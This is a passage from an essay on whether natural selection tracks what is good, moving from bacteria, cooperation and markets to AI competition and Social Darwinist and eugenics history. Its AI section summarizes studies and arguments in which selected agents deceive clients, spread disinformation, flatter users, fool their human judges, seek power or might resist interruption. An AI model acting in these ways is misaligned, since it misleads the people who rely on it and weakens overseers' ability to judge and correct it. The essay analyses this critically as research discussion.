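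In some mixtures, cheats persisted alongside the cooperators, because cheating gives less of an advantage as cheats become more common. In others, the population crashed, which sometimes killed everything and sometimes left only some of the cooperators alive. Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'*, a press report from 2006, says that most of the mixed populations died out, though the laboratory's own summary places more emphasis on the variety of outcomes.

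*Putting theory to the test* (Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster, 2024) reports that biologists have seldom watched a population collapse in this way. It describes a collapse in another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, living on gelatin that it has to digest outside its cells with a shared enzyme. A pump constantly added fresh food and washed cells out, so the bacteria had to keep growing to stay in the vessel. Populations of only enzyme producers stayed dense for about eight days. When Lynn and colleagues added mutants that used the enzyme without making it, three of four populations fell too low to detect. The mutants displaced the producers even though they could not grow without them, because selection favours whichever type is growing faster at the time, regardless of what happens to the population later.

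The conditions here are artificial, because both kinds of bacteria are thoroughly mixed and cannot move elsewhere. When a population is spread over many places, a collapse can even help cooperators. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* (Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues, 2017) describes bacteria engineered to need a shared compound to survive a lethal stress. A crash caused by cheats could rescue cooperation if the population had the right spatial structure, because cooperators are more likely to be among other cooperators when few bacteria survive in each place. *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits* reports a related result in *Myxococcus* itself. When only a small fraction of the population survived each round, the survivors evolved into uniform groups of strong cooperators, but exploiters persisted when the fraction was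 larger.

After the population of one *Myxococcus* cheat crashed, a single mutation restored its ability to make spores. The resulting strain, which Velicer's group named Phoenix, was a new cooperator that displaced the old one and could not be exploited by the cheat it came from. So selection can bring cooperation back after destroying it, provided that some cells survive and the right mutation occurs.

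### When cooperation wins

Cooperation is common in nature, and selection produced it. Genes work together in cells, cells in bodies, and ants in colonies. Biologists have found several ways cooperation can evolve in a prisoner's dilemma, most of which work by making cooperators meet other cooperators more often, or by making defectors who gain now lose later.

Suppose that helping someone reduces the helper's number of offspring by *c* and increases the recipient's by *b*. In simple models, selection can favour helping under the following conditions. The right-hand column assumes *b* = 3 and *c* = 1.

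| What makes helping pay | Condition | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship | Relatedness is greater than c ÷ b | Full siblings (1/2) qualify, but cousins (1/8) don't |
| Meeting again | The chance of another encounter is greater than c ÷ b | More than one chance in three |
| Reputation | The chance of knowing the other's reputation is greater than c ÷ b | More than one chance in three |
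| Fixed neighbours | b ÷ c is greater than the average number of neighbours | Fewer than three neighbours |
| Competition between groups | b ÷ c is greater than 1 + (largest group size ÷ number of groups) | Groups of ten qualify if there are more than five of them |

The kinship condition is called Hamilton's rule, after the British biologist W. D. Hamilton. It works because a gene that makes an animal help its sister has a 50% chance of helping another copy of itself.

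Biologists disagree most about competition between groups. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups*, a later study of Japanese quail, explains that such competition works best when groups are small, consist of relatives and rarely exchange members, and when survivors of a failed group cannot join another. Most biologists think these conditions are rare in nature. Muir deliberately created several of them, and because he kept sisters together, kinship could also have had an effect.

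Repeated meetings can reverse the outcome of the earlier game. Suppose there is a 90% chance of another round after each one, so a pair plays ten rounds on average. Some players use tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each. A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round against a tit-for-tat player and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while the tit-for-tat player gets 9. Two defectors get 10 each. If 90% of the population plays tit-for-tat, the tit-for-tat players average 27.9 and the defectors 13.6, so the defectors die out.

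But if only 1% play tit-for-tat, they average 9.2 and the defectors 10.0, and the cooperators die out. The dividing line is at about 6%. A population of cooperators or one of defectors can therefore last indefinitely under the same rules, depending on the starting mix. An observer can't tell from a population's persistence which of the two is better to live in.

Cooperation can also be bad for everyone outside the group. Four cement companies that bid against one another every month can keep prices high if each is ready to undercut any company that lowers its price first. Repeated dealings sustain this arrangement just as they sustain honesty between a shopkeeper and a regular customer. A defender of the indicator claim has to look at what people are cooperating to do and whom it affects.

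### Complexity

Cooperation is also the best evidence that selection favours complexity. Every animal descends from single-celled organisms that began to live together and divide up the work, and nothing as complex as an eye could have evolved without this cooperation.

But selection also removes complexity. The cheat that gave rise to Phoenix came from a normal strain of *Myxococcus* that evolved in nutrient-rich liquid, where building a mound of spores was useless. According to *Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs*, its lineage picked up 14 mutations there and lost the ability to develop on its own. Cave fish that lose their eyes are a more familiar example.

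The most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than any that existed three billion years ago, but the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that this need not reflect a general trend towards complexity. Life started about as simple as it could be, so lineages had more room to become complex than to become simpler. Random change from that starting point would raise the maximum even if selection did not favour complexity. Gould pointed out that bacteria have stayed simple and are still extraordinarily successful. Selection may still have favoured complexity in particular lineages, but the rise in maximum complexity is poor evidence that it does so in general.

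### What markets select

The mathematician John Williams and the economist Armen Alchian were two of the first people to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They played a hundred rounds in 1950 and often cooperated. That same year, Alchian published "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory", which brought natural selection into modern economics.

Economists usually assumed that firms maximize profit, and critics objected that managers don't know enough to do so. Alchian answered that economists could often make the same predictions without the assumption, because firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their managers were trying to do. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where the cars will be the next day,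 even if none of the drivers knew. Firms also imitate successful competitors, so good methods spread without anyone understanding why they work.

This explains how markets can be more intelligent than the people in them, much as Hayek thought. Alchian was careful to add that a firm has to make a profit to survive, but not the largest possible profit. If every firm in a town is badly run, the least bad will do well. He also stressed the role of luck. If a thousand investment funds picked shares by tossing coins, about one would beat the market ten years in a row, and its manager might well mistake that luck for skill.

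A market might at least be expected to reward people who see the world accurately. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied this in "If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?" (2006). They proved that traders with accurate beliefs are sure to win in the long run, in the sense that traders with inaccurate beliefs end up with a vanishing share of what there is to consume. But the proof needs several conditions:

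- Markets are complete, meaning that people can trade on every event that might affect them.
- The economy's total resources stay within fixed limits.
- Traders are equally patient about consuming now or later.

A small advantage in accuracy can produce a large difference in wealth over many bets. Two traders start with equal wealth and bet repeatedly on a fair coin, dividing their money between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they assign. One correctly thinks that heads has a 50% chance, and the other thinks it has a 60% chance. Each head multiplies the accurate trader's wealth, relative to the other's, by 0.5 ÷ 0.6, and each tail multiplies it by 0.5 ÷ 0.4. A head and a tail together raise it by about 4%. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the accurate trader is nearly eight times as rich as the other.

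Now suppose the accurate trader spends 5% of her wealth each round, while the mistaken one spends only 2%. Over the same hundred tosses, the mistaken trader ends up nearly three times as rich. He is still wrong about the coin, but he saves enough to make up for it. She may also have had the better life, since she spent a larger share of her money.

If markets are incomplete, investors with accurate beliefs can lose wealth to those with inaccurate ones, even when everyone is equally patient. Someone who is too optimistic about an investment may save more to buy it, and the extra saving can add more to their wealth than the bad choice takes away. Real markets are incomplete, since people can't insure against most of what might go wrong in their lives. Blume and Easley's result therefore gives reason to expect some tendency towards accuracy where mistakes are expensive and people can bet against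 them, but it doesn't guarantee that the richest investors are right.

Even a market that rewarded accuracy perfectly might not reward what is good for people. A grain dealer who correctly predicts a famine may relieve it by storing food, or may make more money by hoarding it until people are desperate. A similar problem arises when buyers can't judge what they are getting. Two care homes might charge the same fees, but one saves money by leaving a single nurse on duty at night. If the residents are too confused to complain and their families visit only in the daytime, that home can use the savings to open more branches. Inspecting the homes at night and publishing the results would change which one succeeds, just as Muir changed which hens succeeded. Markets often reward good service, particularly when customers come back and can compare, but someone has to check that they do.

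### Jeremy England and dissipative adaptation

Some writers have looked for the direction of selection in physics instead. The effective accelerationist (e/acc) claim that the universe favours whatever captures and uses up more energy comes from the American physicist Jeremy England. His work is about how matter behaves under a continuous supply of energy, such as sunlight on the earth's surface.

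England starts from an established result about changes that give off heat. For a system in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature, the relation is roughly:

chance of a change ÷ chance of the exact reverse = e^(heat released ÷ kT)

Here *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant, so *kT* is a natural unit of energy at the scale of molecules. A change that releases 10*kT* of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reverse. This is why a broken egg doesn't reassemble itself. The exponential gives only the ratio between the probabilities of a change and its reverse, so it doesn't by itself show that the change is more likely than an alternative that releases less heat.

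In a 2013 paper on self-replication, England used this relation to work out the least heat that a replicator must produce. Other things being equal, this minimum is higher for a replicator that copies itself quickly and seldom falls apart. Producing more heat than the minimum doesn't by itself make a replicator copy itself faster or last longer, and one that wastes energy may lose to one that uses less.

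England set out the idea of dissipative adaptation more fully in 2015. When an outside source keeps driving a collection of particles, they sometimes fall into arrangements that absorb energy from it unusually well. If they then give off that energy as heat, the change is hard to undo. Over time the particles may end up in arrangements that look fitted to the energy source. Computer simulations of chemical networks have shown this effect in some cases, and it could help explain how lifelike order begins before anything reproduces.

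In England's analysis, however, how likely an arrangement is also depends on how much energy it stores and how easily the particles can reach it. In 2021 he and his colleagues reported that a swarm of simple robots, jostling one another as they flapped their arms, settled into orderly patterns in which their motion was least random. So matter under a steady drive does not always move towards whatever absorbs the most energy. England has also objected to people drawing grand conclusions from his physics, complaining in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017 after a Dan Brown novel used a fictional version of him to argue against God.

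Even if futures that dissipate more energy were more likely, that would not make them better. For example, a burning library gives off far more heat than one full of readers, but it is not a better outcome.

The physics also doesn't imply that faster is better. A log releases about the same total heat whether it burns in an hour or smoulders all night, and someone trying to keep warm until morning has good reason to prefer the slow fire. Thermodynamics limits which changes can happen and how much energy they release, but how fast they happen depends on the details of each case. Chemists spend a lot of effort slowing down reactions that release energy, because these reactions often explode when they run fast.

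## What competition among AI systems would select for

People can copy an AI system in minutes, alter it, and drop the versions that lose money. Variation, heredity and differential reproduction could therefore occur among AI systems, much faster than among animals. Several writers have tried to predict which systems would spread under those conditions, and researchers have begun to run small experiments to find out.

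### Losing whatever does not pay

Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued that we should not trust evolution to keep improving things. He granted that the past looks like progress, from microbes to minds, but pointed out that observers exist only where evolution went well enough to produce them. If life died out early on 999 of every 1,000 planets, anyone able to study its history would live on the remaining one, where the record would show steady success.

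Bostrom also thought that evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent things while everything worthwhile disappeared. His first example starts with uploads, human minds running on computers. An upload that maintains its own arithmetic skills has higher costs than one that hires a specialized module for its accounts. The same may be true of language, and eventually of decisions about how to live. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves gradually lose out. The result could be a very rich economy made entirely of unconscious parts, in which "there would be nobody there to benefit from it". In his second example, the workers stay conscious, but competition has removed humour, love, games and anything else that doesn't raise output.

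Bostrom suggests that jokes and songs have survived human competition because they helped our ancestors show off their health and wits. Future workers might instead prove their quality more cheaply by hiring an auditor, much as a bank checks a customer's statements and ignores his expensive watch. Bostrom also warns against judging the future by today's rising incomes. Incomes have been able to grow faster than population for two centuries because humans reproduce slowly and mostly don't try to have as many children as they can. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers could quickly catch up with any growth in the economy.

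The economist Robin Hanson describes such an economy in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). In his forecast, most workers are copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people. Because firms can always make another worker, wages fall to about the cost of running one, and the copies spend most of their waking hours working. Hanson expects most of them to find their lives worth living, since firms would choose to copy people who take well to the life. Spencer similarly hoped that people would come to enjoy whatever society required of them. But competition would favor workers who enjoy their lives only if enjoyment improved their work. If frightened copies produced 1% more, firms would end up using them instead.

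### How fast a small handicap adds up

Suppose that 99% of copyable workers spend 5% of their effort on music, which earns them nothing, and the other 1% only work. All of them spend their earnings on copying themselves. In each round of copying, the musicians then multiply by 0.95 times as much as the pure workers. If the pure workers double, for example, the musicians multiply by 1.9.

| Round of copying | Musicians' share of the population |
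|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 45 | 91% |
| 90 | 49% |
| 135 | 9% |
| 180 | 1% |

For the first 45 rounds, an observer might think that music was safe. The length of a round determines how long the whole change takes. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads might double in days or less. The musicians would fall to 1% in six months at one round a day, or in 180 years at one round a year.

As long as there is room for everyone to multiply, the number of musicians grows every round even as their share shrinks. If there is room for only a million workers, however, the number of musicians falls from 990,000 to about 10,000 by round 180, and to less than one on average after 360 rounds. Bostrom thinks the case with room for everyone would also be a disaster, because the pure workers would use up resources that others could have enjoyed.

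The example assumes that music has no effect on the work. If music kept the musicians fresh enough to produce 6% more in their remaining hours, they would slightly outproduce the pure workers and their share would grow. Customers could have the same effect by paying 6% extra for musicians' work.

The example also assumes that copies never change their habits. Suppose in each round one in a hundred newly copied pure workers took up music, and no musician gave it up. Musicians would then level off at about a fifth of the population. Bostrom warns that it is just as possible for musicians to give up music, and that changes in the two directions would have to balance out for musicians to last.

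A government could also limit how many copies anyone makes, or tax the pure workers. A 5% tax on their output would cancel their advantage, and a slightly higher one would reverse it. Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban on outsourcing, because outsourcing is often the most efficient way to get something done. He also denies that such measures amount to "helping the weak and unfit", since a society's laws help determine who is fit.

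Bostrom suspected that some people would be tempted to accept the outcome anyway, because they would see the fitter winners as "more worthy possessors" of the world's resources. He replied that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but the result still wouldn't be good.

### Agents with looser rules

Bostrom was writing mostly about copied humans. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied similar reasoning to the AI agents that companies and armies might use, in roughly these steps:

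1. Different organizations will give their agents different goals and different constraints.
2. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught.
3. The second agent will generally do better for its owner, so rivals will copy it.
4. Checking an agent's decisions takes time and money, so organizations that stop checking will gain on those that continue.
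5. As agents take over more decisions, including the design of their successors, the most influential ones will be those that deceive people, gather power and protect themselves.

Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning that they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. He thinks this could happen even if some developers build altruistic AI, because others will build less altruistic systems that outcompete it. Unlike Land, he wants to prevent this. His suggestions include designing agents' motivations carefully, constraining what they can do and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

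The third step is the weakest, because extra options help an agent only if nobody reacts to its having them. A bank that was free to take its customers' savings would have more options than an honest bank, but it would soon lose its customers. If buyers can tell which agents obey the law, obeying it is a selling point, because a firm may pay more for an agent that cannot expose it to a lawsuit. Hendrycks's argument is strongest where buyers cannot tell which agents obey the law, or where the harm falls on someone other than the buyer.

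### Twenty calculators in a market

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested what a market would select when no agent in it was trying to be selfish. The twenty agents all ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. In each of 25 rounds, every agent was given an arithmetic problem such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

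In one market, a wrong answer cost an agent 500 units, so it needed to get at least 80% right to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output (a word or piece of a word) cost one unit. An agent that used 310 tokens a round, about the average at the start, went bankrupt in the fifth round. One that used 160 lasted until the seventeenth, and one that used fewer than 100 made a profit even if all its answers were wrong.

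There was also a neutral condition, with no money, in which two agents chosen at random left each round and random survivors supplied the prompts. These are the averages over ten runs of each condition:

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
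| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The change in the neutral condition was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting a prompt tends to make it more elaborate, which helps with sums. So it would be wrong to credit selection with the whole rise from 37% to 94%. The fairer comparison is between final rounds, where fining errors gave 94%, the neutral condition gave 67%, and charging for tokens gave 10%. Both differences from the neutral condition are significant.

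In the second market, agents that wrote less also got more sums wrong, because the model is more accurate when it writes out its working. Nobody had asked for wrong answers, but the prompts that spread contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". The agents couldn't have been scheming, because they had no memory, got no feedback and never learned how the market paid them. In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from the same founder.

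This is good evidence that a market can produce a bad trait that it never directly rewards. The market was artificial, since a real customer who checked a few sums would have stopped paying. But customers often can't check, or don't. Pilgrim and colleagues also point out that most real AI systems have to limit their token use. They tested only one model, and did not try a market that charged for tokens and errors together, which would be more realistic.

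### Winning over clients and audiences

In other experiments, the agents had to persuade somebody. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes fifty contests in which two agents bid for a client's work. Each agent had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and deadlines. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said, and a separate auditor, also GPT-4o, compared their statements with the profiles. After a session, an agent could reflect on it and rewrite its own instructions.

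Before the six models revised anything, none won more than 12% of its bids. Afterwards they won between 20% and 56%, and they also lied more. When GPT-5's instructions did not mention deception, its win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%.

Ying and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", as they conclude. Such a strategy is one that rare newcomers playing a different strategy cannot displace, but each agent revised its instructions only once, and there was no population for a newcomer to enter. The lying also didn't begin with the competition, since every model told at least one falsehood in 84% or more of its sessions before any revision, even without permission to deceive. Permission made the models lie in more of their turns but didn't much change how often they won.

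Agents advised to rely on honest strategies also did well, and Gemini won every contest with this advice. But the auditor still found falsehoods in about 40% of these agents' turns, and Gemini and Kimi made more separate false claims per session than agents that had received no advice. These results therefore show at most that agents trying to be honest can win. When Ying and colleagues moved agents to nine new contests, Qwen won 67% after advice to be honest and 100% after advice to deceive. Agents that had received no advice won between 11% and 22%, so even advice to be honest helped a lot.

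In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained the models rather than only changing their instructions. They had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A simulated audience of twenty people, each with a different personality, chose between two versions of each text, and El and Zou trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. They repeated this for about a thousand products, candidates and news stories. In some runs they also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts.

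Training made the models more persuasive, including to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions 56% of the time. El and Zou found more harmful content in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had been instructed to stay truthful. For example, one trained model invented a silicone material for a watch case, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts increased the most, nearly tripling.

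Disinformation was rare to begin with, so "nearly tripled" means a rise from about 17 posts in a thousand to 48. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose only from 23 in a thousand to 26 at most. El and Zou's abstract also pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation, although the figures for Llama alone are similar. In the tenth comparison, Llama's posts became more engaging while disinformation fell from 78 posts in a thousand to between 55 and 66. This result comes from one small model on one task, but it shows that an audience's preferences can sometimes favour accuracy.

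Some AI agents have also become more cooperative under competition. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents played a game where one player can give something up so that another gains more. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and earned more. Those running GPT-4o became less generous, and those running Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable trend. The rules were the same each time, so the difference came from the models. Because the study had no neutral condition, we can't tell how much of the change came from selection and how much from the way each model rewrites advice.

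### Wolves and dogs

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think Hendrycks has chosen the wrong comparison. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they grant that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but say it works much more like domestication. Wolves had to fend for themselves, whereas people bred dogs to be friendly and obedient. In the same way, developers and customers keep the AI systems that do what they want. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a recorded Foresight Institute talk, Boudry argues that this would hold even in a highly competitive race, because companies would be competing to sell helpful systems.

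Boudry accepts that selection without a breeder is dangerous. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and says it works as well in computers as in living things. He finds Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a machine reason to preserve itself much less convincing. His disagreement with Hendrycks is therefore about who will do the selecting. When the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in 2026 about AI that can evolve, Boudry replied that such AI was "not yet" a Darwinian threat, which leaves room for it to become one.

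*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) explains more fully why AI might lack a wolf's drives. Living things die unless they keep finding food and repairing themselves, and selection gave them hunger, fear and a wish to get ahead of their rivals. A language model does nothing to keep itself going. If the power fails, it stops, and the data centre's staff fix the problem. Users select AI for its usefulness to them, so Heylighen expects it to be submissive and sees no reason why it would want to dominate or exterminate anyone.

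Heylighen's view explains some familiar behaviour well. Chatbots flatter people and agree with them too readily, as one would expect if users reward systems that please them. He admits that this does harm, and cites cases in which people became psychotic or killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged their delusions. Domestication makes an animal suit its breeder's preferences, which isn't always good for the animal or the breeder. For example, people who liked flat faces in dogs bred pugs that struggle to breathe.

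The pugs' trouble is the same kind of side effect that Pilgrim and colleagues found when cheap calculators became inaccurate. It weakens Heylighen's claim that nothing in the way people select AI could produce a desire for power. Someone who hires an agent to run a month-long project wants it to overcome obstacles, get what it needs and not stop halfway. If customers keep the agents that are best at this, they may also get agents that resist interruption, although nobody wanted that. Experiments would have to show whether those traits go together in practice.

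The bidding contests raise a different problem for the comparison with dogs, because the client wanted the most useful bidder and chose the one that sounded most useful. A farmer can see whether a sheepdog gets the sheep into the pen, but people increasingly use AI for work they can't judge so easily, such as legal advice or computer code that nobody reads.

### When the breeder can be fooled

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) presents a model in which humans control selection, as breeders do, and still get a bad result. AI systems design their own successors, and each system's fitness is the amount of computing power people give it to produce more.

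Harris first shows that fitness need not rise. Mutations in animals are mostly small, so offspring resemble their parents, but an AI might design a successor quite unlike itself and much worse. Mean fitness does approach the highest level the systems can reach if fitness has a ceiling and every system has at least some fixed chance of leaving an exact copy that only ever copies itself. These copies preserve a good design even if its other descendants are failures.

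He then supposes that people judge the systems partly by talking to them or by trying to assess their intentions, and that a system can gain by deceiving its judges:

fitness = contribution from real capability + contribution from deception

If capability and deception evolve independently, selection maximizes both, because the system with the most of each has the highest total fitness. Suppose an honest system has a fitness of 8, all from capability, and an equally capable deceiver gets 3 more from deception, for a total of 11. If 99% of the systems are honest at the start, only 1% are honest after about 29 generations. Even a less capable deceiver, with 6 from capability and 3 from deception, gains on the honest system, because its total is 9.

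In the model, deception always gives an advantage. If the judges instead detected more than 27% of deceivers in each generation and gave them no computing power, honesty would win in the example, because a deceiver would then receive less than 8 on average. Harris leaves out this kind of response by the judges, as well as any communication between the AI systems. Real judges would learn from being fooled, but the systems might also get better at fooling them.

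Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as scores on a well-defined task, so that no system gains by misleading a person. He acknowledges that systems might still score well without doing what people wanted. The market for sums, for example, selected agents by token count, which is objective, and those agents still got nine answers in ten wrong. An objective test has to measure the right thing, and people often rely on human judgement because they can't define the right thing well enough to measure it.

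Harris and the defenders of domestication agree that humans control AI systems for now. They would all expect well-behaved systems where the people choosing among them can see how a system behaves and have time to check. But those people are often under competitive pressure themselves, so they may not take the time.

### Whether one developer can step out

A single country or company might protect music and leisure within its own domain, but Bostrom thought that less scrupulous rivals would outgrow it if this reduced its output. He concluded that only a "singleton" could control evolution, meaning a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level. This might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that everyone shared and enforced.

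Bostrom had a permanent policy in mind. The musicians in the copying example lose because they give up 5% in every round, whereas a company that pauses once loses ground only during the pause. If two equal companies each grow by 10% a month and one stops growing for six weeks before resuming, its share of their combined size falls from 50% to about 46% and stays there. If it instead never stops but grows by 9.5% a month, its share falls to about 43% after five years and 25% after twenty. So an occasional pause would probably set a company back less than a permanent handicap, unless the pause comes when a small lead would help the leader pull further ahead. That could happen if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors.

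A company can also use a pause to fix problems in its own systems, whatever its rivals do, and its example might make it easier for them to pause too. But if the race works like a prisoner's dilemma, one company's pause doesn't end it unless others respond.

Developers may be able to escape such a race without anything as sweeping as a singleton. A law requiring safety tests before sale would also constrain foreign developers if most of their customers lived where it applied, because skipping the tests would lose them more in sales than it saved. The law would do little about developers that mainly used their systems themselves, or armies that built their own, so governments would need an agreement covering those cases and a way to check compliance.

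## What happened when selection was used as a standard for policy

Between the 1880s and 1945, people cited selection as a reason to oppose poor relief, defend large fortunes, sterilize people and welcome war. Most of them also disliked something that was succeeding under existing conditions, and wanted to change those conditions so that it would fail.

### Sumner, Carnegie and the businessmen

William Graham Sumner, a former clergyman who taught sociology at Yale, opposed most government help for the poor. In *William Graham Sumner on Social Darwinism*, a passage from the 1880s reprinted in an online history textbook, he argues that free people receive rewards in proportion to what they do. He says the only way to make the results more equal is to take from those who have done better and give to those who have done worse. He concludes that a society must choose between liberty with "survival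 of the fittest" and equality with "survival of the unfittest".

Apart from cases of luck, biology has no such thing as survival of the unfittest. If poor relief helps some kinds of people survive and have more children than others, those people are fitter wherever there is poor relief. Sumner evidently uses "unfittest" to mean people who can't or won't support themselves, and he thinks badly of them for reasons unrelated to how many children they have. His claim about rewards is also doubtful. A mill owner's lazy son may inherit the mill, and its best weaver may lose her job because the price of cotton has risen.

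*William Graham Sumner Part 2*, a libertarian essay, is right that believing in free markets does not make someone a Social Darwinist. Sumner could have made his argument about liberty without mentioning survival, and he applied it to the rich as well. *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism* (Leonard, 2009) points out that Sumner opposed the tariffs that protected American manufacturers, accused the Republican Party of serving plutocrats and condemned the war with Spain.

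The steelmaker Andrew Carnegie relied more on evolution. In his essay "Wealth" (1889), which the same textbook excerpts as *Andrew Carnegie's Gospel of Wealth*, he says that the law of competition may be hard on individuals but is "best for the race" because it ensures that the fittest survive "in every department". He also says that "we cannot evade" this law. He makes both the indicator claim and the inevitability claim.

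Carnegie's own business was a poor example of that law, because for most of the 1870s a tariff of $28 a ton protected his steel rails from British competition. He also didn't think winning entitled him to keep the money. He wrote that a rich man should act as a trustee for his poorer neighbours, recommended heavy taxes on large estates at death, and gave away about $350 million. His idea of trusteeship assumes that people who are good at making money are also good at deciding what others need. But some workers at his company's Homestead steelworks might have preferred higher pay to a library. In 1892 the company cut wages there and broke the union, after a battle in which about ten people died.

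Few American businessmen argued as Carnegie did. Leonard cites the historian Irvin Wyllie, who found that those who defended the economic order hardly ever invoked Darwin. They appealed to religion, the common good, or stories of poor boys who had worked their way up.

In Lochner v. New York (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law limiting bakers to sixty hours' work a week because the majority held that it interfered with freedom of contract. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes objected in his dissent that the Fourteenth Amendment "does not enact Mr. Herbert Spencer's Social Statics", but the majority had not mentioned Spencer or relied on evolution. There is little evidence that ideas about selection shaped American economic policy in this period. Beliefs about liberty and property probably mattered far more.

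### Eugenics

Holmes viewed selection more favorably when the state carried it out. Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, had coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving human populations through selective breeding. He had argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that ability runs in families, and he measured a man's ability by his reputation. He therefore overlooked any gifted ploughman who had never had a chance to become known, and he attributed to heredity the advantages that a judge's son got from his father's position.

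Galton mainly wanted able people to marry early and have more children, but American eugenicists put more effort into preventing people they considered unfit from having any. Indiana passed the first sterilization law in 1907, and more than thirty states eventually had one. Surgeons sterilized over 60,000 people under these laws, about a third of them in California.

Virginia chose Carrie Buck to test its sterilisation law in court. She had become pregnant at seventeen after, by her account, a relative of her foster parents raped her, and the family then had her sent to an institution as feeble-minded. In Buck v. Bell (1927), the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Holmes wrote that a country that can ask its best citizens to die for it can ask a smaller sacrifice of those who "sap the strength of the State". He counted Buck, her mother and her baby as three generations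 of imbeciles. The evidence about the baby, Vivian, was a social worker's impression that she did not look quite normal. Vivian later made her school's honour roll, and died of an illness at eight. Leonard quotes Holmes telling a friend that he had felt close to "the first principle of real reform" when he upheld the law.

Eugenicists often warned that the unfit were having more children than everyone else. Suppose they were right, and a tenth of the population belonged to a group whose couples each raised four children, while all other couples raised two. If people married within their own group, the first group would double each generation, and after three generations it would make up 47% of the population. A biologist would say that its members had twice the fitness of the rest. Eugenicists needed some other standard to call them unfit, and they took it from intelligence tests, ideas of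 respectability and, very often, race.

The American sociologist Edward Ross, who coined the phrase "race suicide", thought that immigrants from southern and eastern Europe and from Asia were better adapted to industrial capitalism than Anglo-Saxons and would outbreed them. He still called the Anglo-Saxons the "higher race", and complained that it "quietly and unmurmuringly eliminates itself". The economist John Commons wrote that competition "has no respect for the superior races". Both men believed that the groups they admired were losing, but they blamed the competition rather than reconsider their ranking of the races.

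Ross and Commons thought free competition was selecting the wrong people, and they wanted the state to step in. This view is almost the opposite of inferring that the winners must be better. In 1924, with support from eugenicists, Congress severely restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe. Royal Meeker, later Woodrow Wilson's commissioner of labor, favoured a minimum wage partly because it would put people he considered unfit out of work. He thought the state should support them completely and prevent "the multiplication of the breed", instead of subsidizing their wages.

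A eugenicist could make the position consistent by treating the nation as the competitor. People with large families might outreproduce others in their country yet make it less able to compete with other countries, just as a hen that pecks her cage-mates may do well while the cage as a whole does badly. But the eugenicist would then have to show that people like Carrie Buck weakened the nation and that their children would inherit whatever was wrong with them, and Virginia did not show either.

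Sterilization would also have worked slowly, even if the eugenicists had been right about heredity. Suppose that a single recessive gene disables one person in a hundred, so that only people who inherit a harmful copy from both parents are affected. The harmful version then makes up a tenth of all copies of the gene, and nine in ten of those harmful copies are in healthy carriers, whom nobody would think of sterilizing. If no affected person ever has children, the harmful version's share after *n* generations is:

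share after *n* generations = starting share ÷ (1 + *n* × starting share)

If a disability is caused by a recessive gene with a starting frequency of 0.1, and no one with the disability has children, it takes about 22 generations, or more than five hundred years, to reduce the disability to one person in a thousand. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917. Ronald Fisher, a committed eugenicist, pointed out that the number of affected people would fall by about 17% in the first generation alone. His figure is correct for a disability caused this way, but no single gene causes "feeble-mindedness", a category broad enough to include a girl who had become pregnant outside marriage.

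### Bernhardi, Kellogg and the test of war

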